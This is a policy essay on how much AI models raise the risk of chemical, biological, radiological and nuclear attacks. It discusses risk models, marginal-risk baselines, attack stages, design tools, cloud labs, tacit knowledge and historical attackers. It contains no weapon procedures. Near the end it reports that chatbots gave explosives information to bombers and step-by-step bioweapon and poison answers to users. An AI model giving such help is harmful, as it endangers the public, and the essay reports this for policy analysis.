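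Saving time matters because more people will persist with a shorter project. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from how long a novice would need to cause harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. Suppose ten people would devote a year to a project and 100 would devote a month. A model that cut the work from a year to a month would multiply the number of attempts by ten, even if it revealed nothing secret. A shorter project also gives neighbours, suppliers and the police less time to notice.

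The size of the effect depends on which tasks take up the most time. If reading takes two weeks of a two-year project and the rest is practical work, a model that reduces the reading to an afternoon shortens the project very little.

### A simple model of risk

The different kinds of uplift can be put into one calculation:

**successful attacks a year = people with a motive × share who try each year × share of attempts that succeed**

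**expected harm a year = successful attacks a year × harm per attack**

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the calculation works.

| Invented case | People with a motive | Share who try each year | Share of attempts that succeed | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| AI doubles the success rate | 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
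| AI also raises attempts by half | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.03 |

Without AI, ten people try each year and each has a one in a thousand chance of success, which gives an average of one successful attack a century. With both changes, the average is about one every 33 years. The risk triples because the factors multiply, although neither change alone more than doubles it. If each attack killed 500 people, expected deaths would rise from 5 a year to 15. If AI also doubled the number of deaths per attack, expected deaths would reach 30 a year.

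*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar division for hacking. It distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. These correspond roughly to the success rate, the number of attempts and the harm per attack. The method is harder to apply to CBRN weapons because successful CBRN attacks are very rare, while hacking is common enough to give researchers real cases to work from.

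An average success rate can also hide large differences between people. Suppose nine of the ten people who try have no chance of succeeding, and the tenth, a trained scientist, has a 1% chance. The yearly figure is still 0.01. If AI raises the scientist's chance to 2%, it adds 0.01 attacks a year. If it instead gives each of the nine novices a 0.1% chance, it adds 0.009. The expert uplift and the novice uplift add almost the same risk, but the police would have to look for different people in each case.

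#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out deterrence because it treats the share of people who try as fixed. People are less likely to try if they expect to fail or be caught. A model that improves the chance of success may therefore also encourage more attempts, so an estimate that changes only the success rate will probably be too low. It could be too high if the extra people who try are less capable than those who would have tried anyway, because they would lower the average success rate.

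The calculation also includes the chance of detection in the success rate instead of showing it separately. A plotter who uses a company's chatbot may leave records that a library book would not, so the same model can both improve his plan and make his arrest more likely. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the company cannot monitor his use. Defences can also improve in response to a threat, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recommends that estimates of added risk take this into account. It gives the example of existing email filters, which can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

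Finally, attempts may not be independent. One success could inspire imitators or give them a working method, while an error in a popular model could make many attempts fail in the same way. If attacks were independent, an average of 0.03 a year would mean about a 26% chance of at least one in ten years. If they came in clusters, the same average would mean a smaller chance of at least one attack but a greater chance of several. Planners deciding how much medicine to stockpile therefore need to know whether attacks are likely to cluster, as well as their average rate.

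### Marginal risk and the dispute over the baseline

Marginal risk is a measure of danger, unlike uplift, which describes what a person can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the additional risk that an AI model or system introduces compared with a relevant baseline. In the invented example, the total risk with AI is 0.03 attacks a year and the marginal risk is 0.02. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) says that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good figures for the total.

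The difficulty lies in the words "relevant baseline". Three candidates dominate the debate.

An **internet-only baseline** compares people using the AI model with people who have a search engine and published sources but no AI model. It measures everything that AI has added, including what earlier models contributed. However, hardly any attacker now lacks access to AI, since anyone can use a chatbot and search engines display AI-written answers. The comparison may therefore attribute to the newest model help that people could already get from an older one.

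Uplift can be measured against **older models**, either the developer's previous model or those available at an earlier date. This isolates what has changed, which helps a company decide whether a new release needs stronger safeguards. But if the earlier model was already dangerous, a small difference is not reassuring.

**The best open-weight model.** Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so an attacker will have access to it whatever other developers do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to new open-weight releases and says that one that only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. It also finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare new models with what is already available. Running a large model privately takes equipment and some skill, so a particular novice may be unable to use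 a model that is in principle available to everyone.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether a model gives uplift. A model that helps far more than a search engine, but no more than an open-weight model released last month, gives large uplift over the search engine and none over the other model. California's legislature in effect chose a baseline without AI in SB 53, because the law's exclusion for public information covers only sources other than foundation models. A developer cannot use that exclusion by pointing out that a competitor's model would have given the same answer.

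### When the baseline moves

A baseline that includes the latest models rises every time a developer releases a better one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers agree to release a model only if it raises the risk by no more than 25% over the most dangerous model already available. They then release ten models in turn, each raising the risk by 10%. All ten pass, but the risk grows from 0.01 attacks a year to about 0.026. If the baseline were the internet alone, the third model would have failed, because the total increase had reached 33% by then.

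*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger, finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use, and recommends that they do so. Raman and colleagues are particularly concerned about open-weight models because each release raises the baseline permanently, whereas a company can lower it again by withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers. A post on the internet forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects more bluntly, calling the concept another excuse to keep building dangerous systems.

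Developers can reasonably reply that a company can change only the risk its own model adds. If an eleventh developer in the invented example withheld its model, the risk would stay at about 0.026, because the other ten models would still be available. The public would lose the benefits of the new model and gain little safety. Anthropic used this reasoning in its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. As Williams and colleagues quote it, the policy allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because the added risk "attributable to us would be small". The company also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

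The arithmetic in the reply is sound, but it depends on conditions that may not hold. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist may use the best-known chatbot, and that chatbot's safeguards then matter even if a more dangerous model exists. Developers also often lack the information to judge a competitor's model, so they may relax their own safeguards because they have misjudged it.

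A released model also becomes part of the baseline against which the next company measures uplift. Ten developers can each say truthfully that they added little, and none of them is responsible for the total. A government could set rules for all of them at once, so it has more reason to keep measuring uplift against the internet alone, even if a company deciding on a single release reasonably uses a baseline that includes earlier models.

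## The kinds of AI assistance that worry policymakers, and the barriers that remain

AI assistance adds to the danger only if it helps at a point where an attacker would otherwise have failed. Policy documents usually divide the path to an attack into four broad stages. Planning means choosing a weapon and working out what making it would involve. Acquisition means getting the materials and equipment, production means making a working weapon in sufficient quantity, and delivery means using it against people. An attacker has to complete all four, so the authorities can prevent an attack by blocking any one of them.

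Callahan's office based its advice on this asymmetry. She told GZERO Media that the aim was "pathway defeat", or creating points along the way where an attempt can fail. She expected AI to lower barriers but said that physically making a weapon "remains hard" and that studying the subject had left her more optimistic.

The figures below are invented to illustrate why the stage matters. Each percentage is the share of attackers reaching a stage who get through it.

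| Invented case | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Delivery | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| AI makes planning certain to succeed | 100% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.2% |
| AI makes production easier | 50% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0.5% |

Perfect help with planning only doubles the chance of success, because half of the attackers would have completed that stage without it, while partial help with production multiplies the chance by five. So the second premise, that AI removes an important barrier, depends on which stages stop attackers now and whether AI helps with those.

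### Gathering and explaining information

General-purpose models help most with planning. A chatbot can collect and explain published material, and it can also raise problems the user did not know to ask about, which a search engine rarely does. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes exercises in which models gave no detailed instructions for making a weapon but offered guidance on operational planning. Bengio and colleagues add that models can help users with both regulatory and technical obstacles, so some of the help extends to acquisition.

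*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats this kind of help for inexperienced people as the most immediate risk of misuse. Chan and colleagues point out that someone working alone still lacks practical skill, whereas an organised group can pass the same information to members who have that skill.

Information cannot replace materials, premises or practice. Even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily become expertise in weapons, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of work by its biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Better information is therefore decisive only for the few people who already have nearly everything else, such as a trained group that lacks one speciality or an employee with legitimate access to a laboratory.

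### Troubleshooting laboratory work

Experiments often fail for reasons that are not in the written procedure. A scientist would normally ask a more experienced colleague what went wrong, but a user can now describe the failure to a model, or show it a photograph, and get a list of likely causes. Bengio and colleagues report that models can also give this advice in real time, by video and audio. Because this advice helps with production, it could matter more than a good explanation at the planning stage.

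The best evidence concerns people with some training. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of cooperating AI agents that helps plan gene-editing experiments and writes the procedures. Junior researchers used it to edit genes successfully, but they worked in a proper laboratory on a legitimate project and could presumably have asked someone for help. A beginner with improvised equipment would have neither a proper laboratory nor anyone to ask.

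A model can diagnose a problem only from what the user notices and reports, and a beginner may not realise that a colour or texture is unusual. Acting on good advice also means repeating the experiment, which takes time and materials that someone working in secret may be short of. Troubleshooting probably helps most when a person is already close to succeeding.

### Biological design tools

Chatbots mostly help people use existing knowledge, but biological design tools might produce something new. Researchers train these tools on data such as protein structures and genetic sequences. Most process only biological data, so unlike chatbots they cannot recognise a malicious request and refuse it.

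AI tools for designing proteins and genomes have improved quickly. Chan and colleagues list several AI-designed proteins that worked in the laboratory despite bearing little resemblance to natural ones. Researchers have also used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses were viable. Bengio and colleagues call this the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome, though the virus does not infect people. A later analysis found that Evo 2's viable designs stayed close to known sequences, which suggests that the model was varying a familiar virus more than inventing a new one. Chan and colleagues warn that this does not remove the safety concern, because a close variant of something dangerous could also be dangerous.

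Chan and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. They distinguish between predicting what a protein does, designing a new protein, writing a genome, building a living organism from it, and giving that organism hazardous properties. A model that manages one may fail at the next. CSIS similarly judges that designing novel organisms with relative ease is well beyond today's most advanced systems, but adds that the ability may be closer than it seems.

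Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models produced designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. But someone still has to build and test a design, and AI-generated designs often fail. A drug company expects most of its candidates to fail and has the staff and equipment to test many of them. An attacker would take longer to test designs and would have difficulty hiding the work, but without testing could not be confident that a design would work.

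The same applies to chemistry. In one early demonstration, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, some known and some new. The demonstration showed how easily someone could turn a useful tool to a harmful purpose, but not that anyone could make the new molecules or that they would be better weapons than the known ones.

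Design tools mainly help specialists and governments, who can judge a design and have the means to build it. Their most serious effect would be to make the worst possible attack more severe. Software companies are now adding chat interfaces that let less skilled people run the tools, but Bengio and colleagues find little research on how much this changes the risk.

Many of the tools are free to download. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. The surveyors gave about 13 of those (23%) a high rating for potential misuse, and eight of the 13 (61.5%) were fully open source. A government could reasonably hope to keep track of 13 tools, but it could not recall the copies people had already made of the eight open ones. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

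### AI agents and remote laboratories

An AI agent breaks a goal into steps, runs software or equipment to carry them out, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Agents could therefore do some of an attacker's work, whereas a chatbot only gives advice.

Chan and colleagues describe several AI agents that have run physical experiments. Coscientist, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, designed and carried out chemical reactions on automated equipment. BioMARS controls a two-armed robot that grows and maintains cells, with results comparable to manual work. An OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. These are routine tasks, and in each case people had first built the equipment and connected it to the software. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service cited Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, among those who play down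 what AI can currently do in the biosciences.

Few attackers own laboratory robots, so policymakers worry about cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), scientists using Transcriptic, an early cloud laboratory company, signed up through a website and either chose a standard procedure or worked with the company on a new one. Software then controlled each step, and customers could watch the data arrive remotely.

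SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes today's cloud laboratories as fully automated and paired with AI agents that help with analysis. It considers them a challenge for export controls, which governments designed largely for goods and technology that cross borders. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots perform it in another. It adds that automation lowers the barrier for malicious users for the same reason it helps legitimate ones.

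Cloud laboratories most help someone who understands the science but lacks a laboratory or practical skill. An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that they can shorten some experiments from months to hours. But people still have to oversee and carry out the work, so an attacker would need the provider's staff to help or fail to notice.

The cloud laboratory sector is also small for now. RAND, an American research organisation, catalogued 15 such organisations worldwide, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who warn of the danger have exaggerated the number. If RAND's figure is roughly right, governments could speak to every provider.

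Providers also have some control over what customers do. Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial provider, verifies its users and checks their commands against a set of authorised experiments, according to *Safe-SDL* (2026). A customer who wanted to run an experiment outside that set would therefore have to ask, and the company would have a record of the request. But research useful for a weapon can look much like ordinary research, so staff who see every step may still not recognise its purpose. Defense One reported that the CWMD Office recommended more oversight of access to remote-controlled laboratories. Such oversight would not cover automated equipment that a group owned itself, which could become the larger problem if the equipment gets much cheaper.

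An attacker might also combine these kinds of help, using a chatbot to plan, a design tool to propose a molecule and an agent to run the experiments. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators usually test one tool at a time. Their results could understate the risk if the tools work well together, or overstate it if one tool's mistakes spoil the work of the next.

### What limits an attacker in each weapon class

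Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which an AI model cannot supply, so the same model may be a serious concern for one class of weapon and a minor one for another. The table summarizes the main differences.

| Class | Main limit on an attacker | Where AI could help most | How harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material, which is rare, closely guarded and very hard to produce | Design and engineering, once a programme has the material | With the number and power of the weapons |
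| Biological | Skill in handling living organisms and turning them into a weapon | Planning, troubleshooting and, for experts, design | Can spread from person to person |
| Chemical | Controlled ingredients, and safe production in quantity | Planning and solving production problems | With the amount released |
| Radiological | Access to strong radioactive material | Planning | With the amount of material and the area it contaminates |

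#### Nuclear weapons

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed many former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, compares nuclear and biological weapons in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. A nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium in a form not found in nature. The technology for producing it is expensive, has few other uses, and is hard to conceal. Even very good advice from AI does not remove this barrier.

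Nuclear weapons also require expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites 1990s research, based on interviews with American weapons scientists, that found a civilian physicist needed five to ten years to become a weapons physicist. AI might shorten that training. This would be of little use to a terrorist group with no fissile material, but it could help a government that already had some.

#### Why biological weapons get most attention

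Biological weapons worry policymakers for three main reasons. Some diseases spread from person to person, so an attack can harm far more people than it first exposes. Hospitals, universities and drug companies need much of the same equipment and material, so governments can't guard it as they guard plutonium. And scientists share their findings widely, because medicine depends on it. According to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays on policy towards state programmes, controls on materials or knowledge are likely to be an unreliable way to stop governments from developing these weapons, for much the same reason.

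If materials are fairly easy to get, more of the difficulty lies in knowledge and skill, which are also what AI is most likely to supply. The case for concern about AI is therefore strongest for biological weapons, though people disagree about how much of the necessary skill a model can provide.

Administrative arrangements also affect which threats get official attention. Callahan told GZERO Media that her office focused on chemical and biological threats partly because AI was further advanced in those fields and models already contained some of the relevant information. The Department of Energy was also writing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats, so her office's silence on those threats does not show that officials thought they posed no danger.

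#### Chemical and radiological weapons

The ingredients for chemical weapons are easier to get than fissile material, since industry uses many of them, but governments restrict the most dangerous. Unlike a pathogen, a toxic chemical does not multiply after its release, so an attacker must make or steal a large amount to cause mass casualties, and avoid being poisoned while doing so. AI could help with the chemistry, but the attacker would still need equipment and ingredients.

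The controls can also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI. The legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal programme for securing dangerous chemicals, lapsed in 2023, and in 2024 Callahan wanted Congress to restore the programme.

Governments have recently used chemical weapons without any apparent need for AI. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) cite Russia's use of a chemical agent in Ukraine and Syria's chemical attacks, and complain that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons get the headlines instead. They want officials to rely on a proper threat assessment before letting such scenarios take priority over existing dangers. This is a good argument about priorities, but it is weaker against the claim that AI could help people who cannot currently make a weapon, because Russia's and Syria's weapons programmes already had experts. Bengio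 and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones, so there is less evidence on how much AI helps with chemical weapons.

A radiological weapon is technically the simplest of the four because it does not require a nuclear explosion. The main obstacle is getting radioactive material strong enough to do serious harm, most of which belongs to hospitals, industry and other licensed users. Such a weapon would usually cause more contamination and disruption than death. Its simplicity also leaves less for AI to contribute. Gupta and colleagues found radiological uplift in written plans, but a better plan does not supply the material.

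### The tacit-knowledge objection

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that AI does not provide the knowledge attackers have lacked, because much of what they need to know to make a biological weapon is tacit. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that it includes muscle memory and sense memory, which scientists acquire from mentors in the laboratory. For example, experienced biologists can tell at a glance whether cells are healthy but may struggle to explain how they know.

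Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon from these alone, and took five years to produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the factory's equipment, staff and local conditions took three years of experiments and tests, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

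These were trained people with government support, and they had better instructions than any terrorist is likely to find. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives two more examples in her interview with Hear This Idea. Leading Soviet virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work at a new institute, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American scientists, who had no one to teach them at first, told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

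She counts only two countries that succeeded in developing biological weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union, and regards even their success as limited. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* cites a study that found 23 countries had or probably had a programme at some time since 1915. The gap between these figures supports her view that biological weapons are hard to make, but it may exaggerate the difficulty, because governments end weapons programmes for political and military reasons as well as technical ones.

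#### Skill that belongs to a group

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is more than a collection of laboratory tips. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team whose members each know only a part, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits also affect whether people share mistakes and learn from one another. Secret programmes are especially bad at this because keeping people apart to prevent leaks also stops them from learning.

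After making a dangerous organism, a programme must also produce it in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to release it. Each step requires different skills and adds new chances of failure. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had contamination problems that they sometimes could not solve. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises studies of AI for concentrating on the first steps and then drawing conclusions about the whole process.

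Experts can make the same mistake. She told Hear This Idea that she once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular biological weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe the process from beginning to end, and at each stage he mentioned something else the terrorists would have to know or obtain. By the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

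Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University who also studies weapons programmes, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI and bio threat assessments*. She writes that AI could be a concern for bioweapons development, but that this possibility "remains distant". Her main subject is how governments might use AI to detect secret programmes. She argues that AI systems cannot assess the tacit knowledge involved in weapons work, because they rely on information that someone has recorded or measured. The same limit would presumably apply to a model advising an attacker, unless people can put more of that knowledge into words than she supposes.

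### How far coaching answers the objection

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people can put much tacit knowledge into words, and that safety assessments that rely on it as a barrier create a false sense of security. They examined the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and found that all three could accurately guide a user through producing a live virus in a laboratory.

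Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can master difficult practical work. However, he was making an explosive, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are much less predictable than other weapons materials, and that experience with one organism helps little with another. The conversations with the models tested the quality of the instructions, but not whether a novice could carry them out, and the Soviet factory's experience suggests that good instructions are not enough.

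Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit" means. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. All the models tested beat a strong individual expert's score, though none beat the experts' consensus. But multiple-choice questions can only test knowledge that somebody has managed to write down, so by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition, the test covers only the part of tacit knowledge that people can make explicit. That part may still be important, since would-be attackers could fail because they lacked a tip that any specialist would know.

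The better reply to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is that AI can coach. The Soviet factory needed visitors because its staff needed someone to answer questions and spot what they were doing wrong, which written instructions could not provide. A model with a camera feed can do both to some extent, at any hour. She answers that a novice cannot tell when the model is mistaken, and that even faultless instructions do not give anyone laboratory skill. The point about mistakes will weaken if models become more accurate. The point about skill should hold for longer, although a novice can practise repeatedly with a model's help, and a robot can do some of the work that once required trained people.

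Her historical evidence also has limits. She notes that after every advance in biotechnology since the 1980s, people have predicted that bioweapons would become easier to make, and she thinks the predictions about AI repeat the pattern. But those earlier technologies made particular tasks easier without helping anyone learn the rest, whereas a model can explain both the new tools and the old ones. The American and Soviet programmes were also meant to produce reliable weapons that an army could store and use in large quantities. A terrorist might accept something much cruder, so the years those programmes took are probably a poor guide to the minimum time an attack would require.

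Coaching helps much less with the problems of organisation and testing that she raises. A group must still find people it can trust, divide the work among them and keep them cooperating for months or years without attracting attention. It must adapt every procedure to the equipment it has, and it can learn whether something works only by trying it. AI can suggest what to try next, but it cannot make an organism grow faster or show without an experiment that a product will survive storage and release. The Belfer Center also considers the physical obstacles important, though it thinks they are weakening.

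These remaining barriers hinder a lone beginner more than a state laboratory or a well-funded group that already includes scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests that the National Academies or the National Institutes of Health find out how far AI reduces them by studying scientists who use AI in their own experiments and recording where it helps, where the scientists get stuck and how they solve the problem. Such a study would require no work on weapons.

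## Who would use such help

The third premise in the argument for government action is that some actors would use AI to seek a CBRN weapon. Very few actors are likely to do so, and the potential users range from an individual with a grudge to a government with its own laboratories.

### Individuals, groups and states

Lone individuals may act out of ideology, anger or despair. They usually have little money, no laboratory and no colleagues to point out their mistakes, though they also have no accomplices who might inform on them. AI would probably add more to their knowledge than to anyone else's, but they would still face nearly all the practical barriers. The main exception is an insider with scientific training and legitimate access to dangerous material, who needs much less help.

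An individual who wants to kill many people also has easier ways to do it than making a CBRN weapon. In 2016, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida. An AI model that made CBRN weapons somewhat easier to make might not change the choice of an attacker like him, because a gun would still be easier to get and more likely to work.

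Terrorist groups can raise money, rent premises and divide up the work, but most don't want a weapon of mass destruction. A group that hopes to win concessions or public support would probably lose both by killing thousands indiscriminately. Brookings (2016), a Washington think tank, describes jihadists as an exception. They have shown an interest in such weapons since the early 1990s, and they treat violence as an end in itself to an unusual degree. AI could give such a group specialist knowledge that none of its members has.

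States may want these weapons for deterrence, war or covert killing. AI would mainly save their specialists time and, in some fields, suggest new designs. A government has more to lose from retaliation than a terrorist does, but it can keep a programme going for decades.

State-backed groups fall in between. A sponsor may give them weapons, parts and training, but withhold anything so destructive that the victims would blame the sponsor. AI could make such a group less dependent on what its sponsor is willing to share.

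### The record since 1995

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, is the best evidence of what a determined group can do. It had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists. On March 20, 1995, its members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The barriers to making a chemical weapon did not stop the cult altogether, but it killed far fewer people than its wealth and expertise might suggest.

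In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, letters containing anthrax reached American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters carried Islamist slogans, which made it look as though terrorists had acquired a biological weapon. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher who worked for the US government, had acted alone. He already had the knowledge, material and secure laboratory that most attackers lack, so a chatbot could have given him little help.

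Al-Qaeda talked about weapons of mass destruction more than it worked on them. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Al-Qaeda had probably bought nothing more than radioactive waste. Evidence found that year suggested that its entire budget for such weapons was between $2,000 and $4,000, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

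Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off crude chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, later said that the explosions, not the chemical, caused all the deaths. Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had about 30,000 fighters and at its height could tax more people than live in New York City. It used crude chemical devices dozens of times. It also made a chemical agent used in the First World War, but only at low concentrations. Jihadists in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025 tried to produce a poison, but none managed to use it.

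### Peter Bergen's argument

Peter Bergen, a national security analyst and a vice president of the think tank New America, concluded from this record in September 2026 that the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after 2001 was largely hype. He thinks this hype helped take the United States to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. But he also thinks AI and synthetic biology may now make that fear realistic, because they could remove the barriers that stopped earlier terrorists.

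The record supports his view of the past, and forecasts from the time look poor. The Cato Institute account cites a claim that almost three-quarters of more than 200 senior executives expected a major terrorist strike on the United States by the end of 2004, one that might well involve such weapons, but no such strike came. However, al-Qaeda spent only $4,000, so its failure is weak evidence of how a serious effort would have ended. American forces also killed or captured many of the chemical bombers in Iraq, which may have kept them from improving. Aum Shinrikyo is better evidence that the weapons are hard to make, because it spent heavily and employed scientists.

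Bergen's case about the future deserves the same scrutiny, and it rests on four kinds of evidence.

Bergen begins with what AI can design, citing the AI-written viruses that infect bacteria and the drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules. Neither result came from a terrorist or produced a weapon, and he accepts that making a new virus is still highly complex and needs special laboratories. By his own account, much of what stopped earlier groups is still in place.

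He also points out that terrorists are often well educated. In a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and a colleague found that every mastermind had a university degree and that more than half of all the attackers had attended university. Engineering was the most popular subject. Some terrorists could therefore plausibly follow technical advice. But this same generation of terrorists achieved little with chemical and biological weapons, so their education cannot explain why the next generation would do better. Engineers are also not microbiologists, and people who carried out major attacks are probably more capable than the average recruit.

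His best evidence that terrorists are willing to use AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the militant group Boko Haram, who said that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that members of Islamic State had come to train them in person. This is good evidence that terrorists will use AI for more than propaganda and will teach others to do the same. But none of the work involved CBRN weapons, and the group used AI only to get better at a kind of attack it already knew.

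Bergen finds the present warnings more credible than those of 2002 because they come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. These executives know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of who wants a biological weapon, and they have commercial reasons to emphasise how powerful their products are. Officials in 2002 were wrong even though they also knew things that the public did not.

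Bergen therefore makes a reasonable case that an AI-assisted attack is possible, but a much weaker case that it is likely. He writes in one place that terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens, but in another only that the new tools could potentially help them do so. Sceptics also face a difficulty, because every failure on record involved people who worked without capable AI. If AI removes even one of the barriers that mattered most, those failures will be a poor guide to future attempts.

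### The lone actor with a virus

Much official concern has centred on the untrained individual who uses a chatbot to start a pandemic. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) call this figure the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and argue that preoccupation with it has left terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined".

Making a chemical weapon, or a biological weapon that does not spread from person to person, involves different steps from making a pandemic virus. A company that has tested whether its model can help someone make a pandemic virus therefore cannot assume that the model is safe with respect to these other weapons. AI might also help a buyer evade export controls, and such help matters more to a government programme or an organised group than to someone working alone.

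Hersman and Nelson add that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one. They offer no example, and the history is evidence against this, since groups that used crude chemical weapons mostly kept to those weapons. Their criticism doesn't depend on this claim. A society can suffer badly from an attack that kills 200 people, and it would be odd to ignore a more probable attack because a less probable one would be worse.

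Others want attention to move away from CBRN weapons altogether. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI, with better robots and sensors, to let ever smaller groups carry out targeted violence from a distance, and notes that security debates have generally concentrated on more dramatic possibilities. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Islamic State operatives have asked AI for help with homemade bombs and the remote-controlled vehicles to carry them. These arguments are about how to divide limited official attention, and they do not show that the CBRN danger is small.

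### What police and companies have found

The clearest evidence that attackers use AI comes from two American bombings in 2025, both with conventional explosives. In the first, on New Year's Day, a soldier named Matthew Livelsberger killed himself in Las Vegas as his vehicle blew up outside a Trump hotel. MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* reports that, according to police, he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and the laws on obtaining the materials. The local sheriff called it the first case he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device.

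In May 2025, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. According to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025), chat records showed he had researched explosives with an AI program. Police also arrested another man on suspicion of supplying large amounts of chemicals for making explosives.

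Both men set off explosions, but it is unclear whether AI made the difference. People built bombs from published instructions long before chatbots existed, and the records show what the men asked but not what they would have done without AI. In Palm Springs, the alleged supplier may have contributed more than the software did.

#### Requests to chatbots

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and no federal law required it to.

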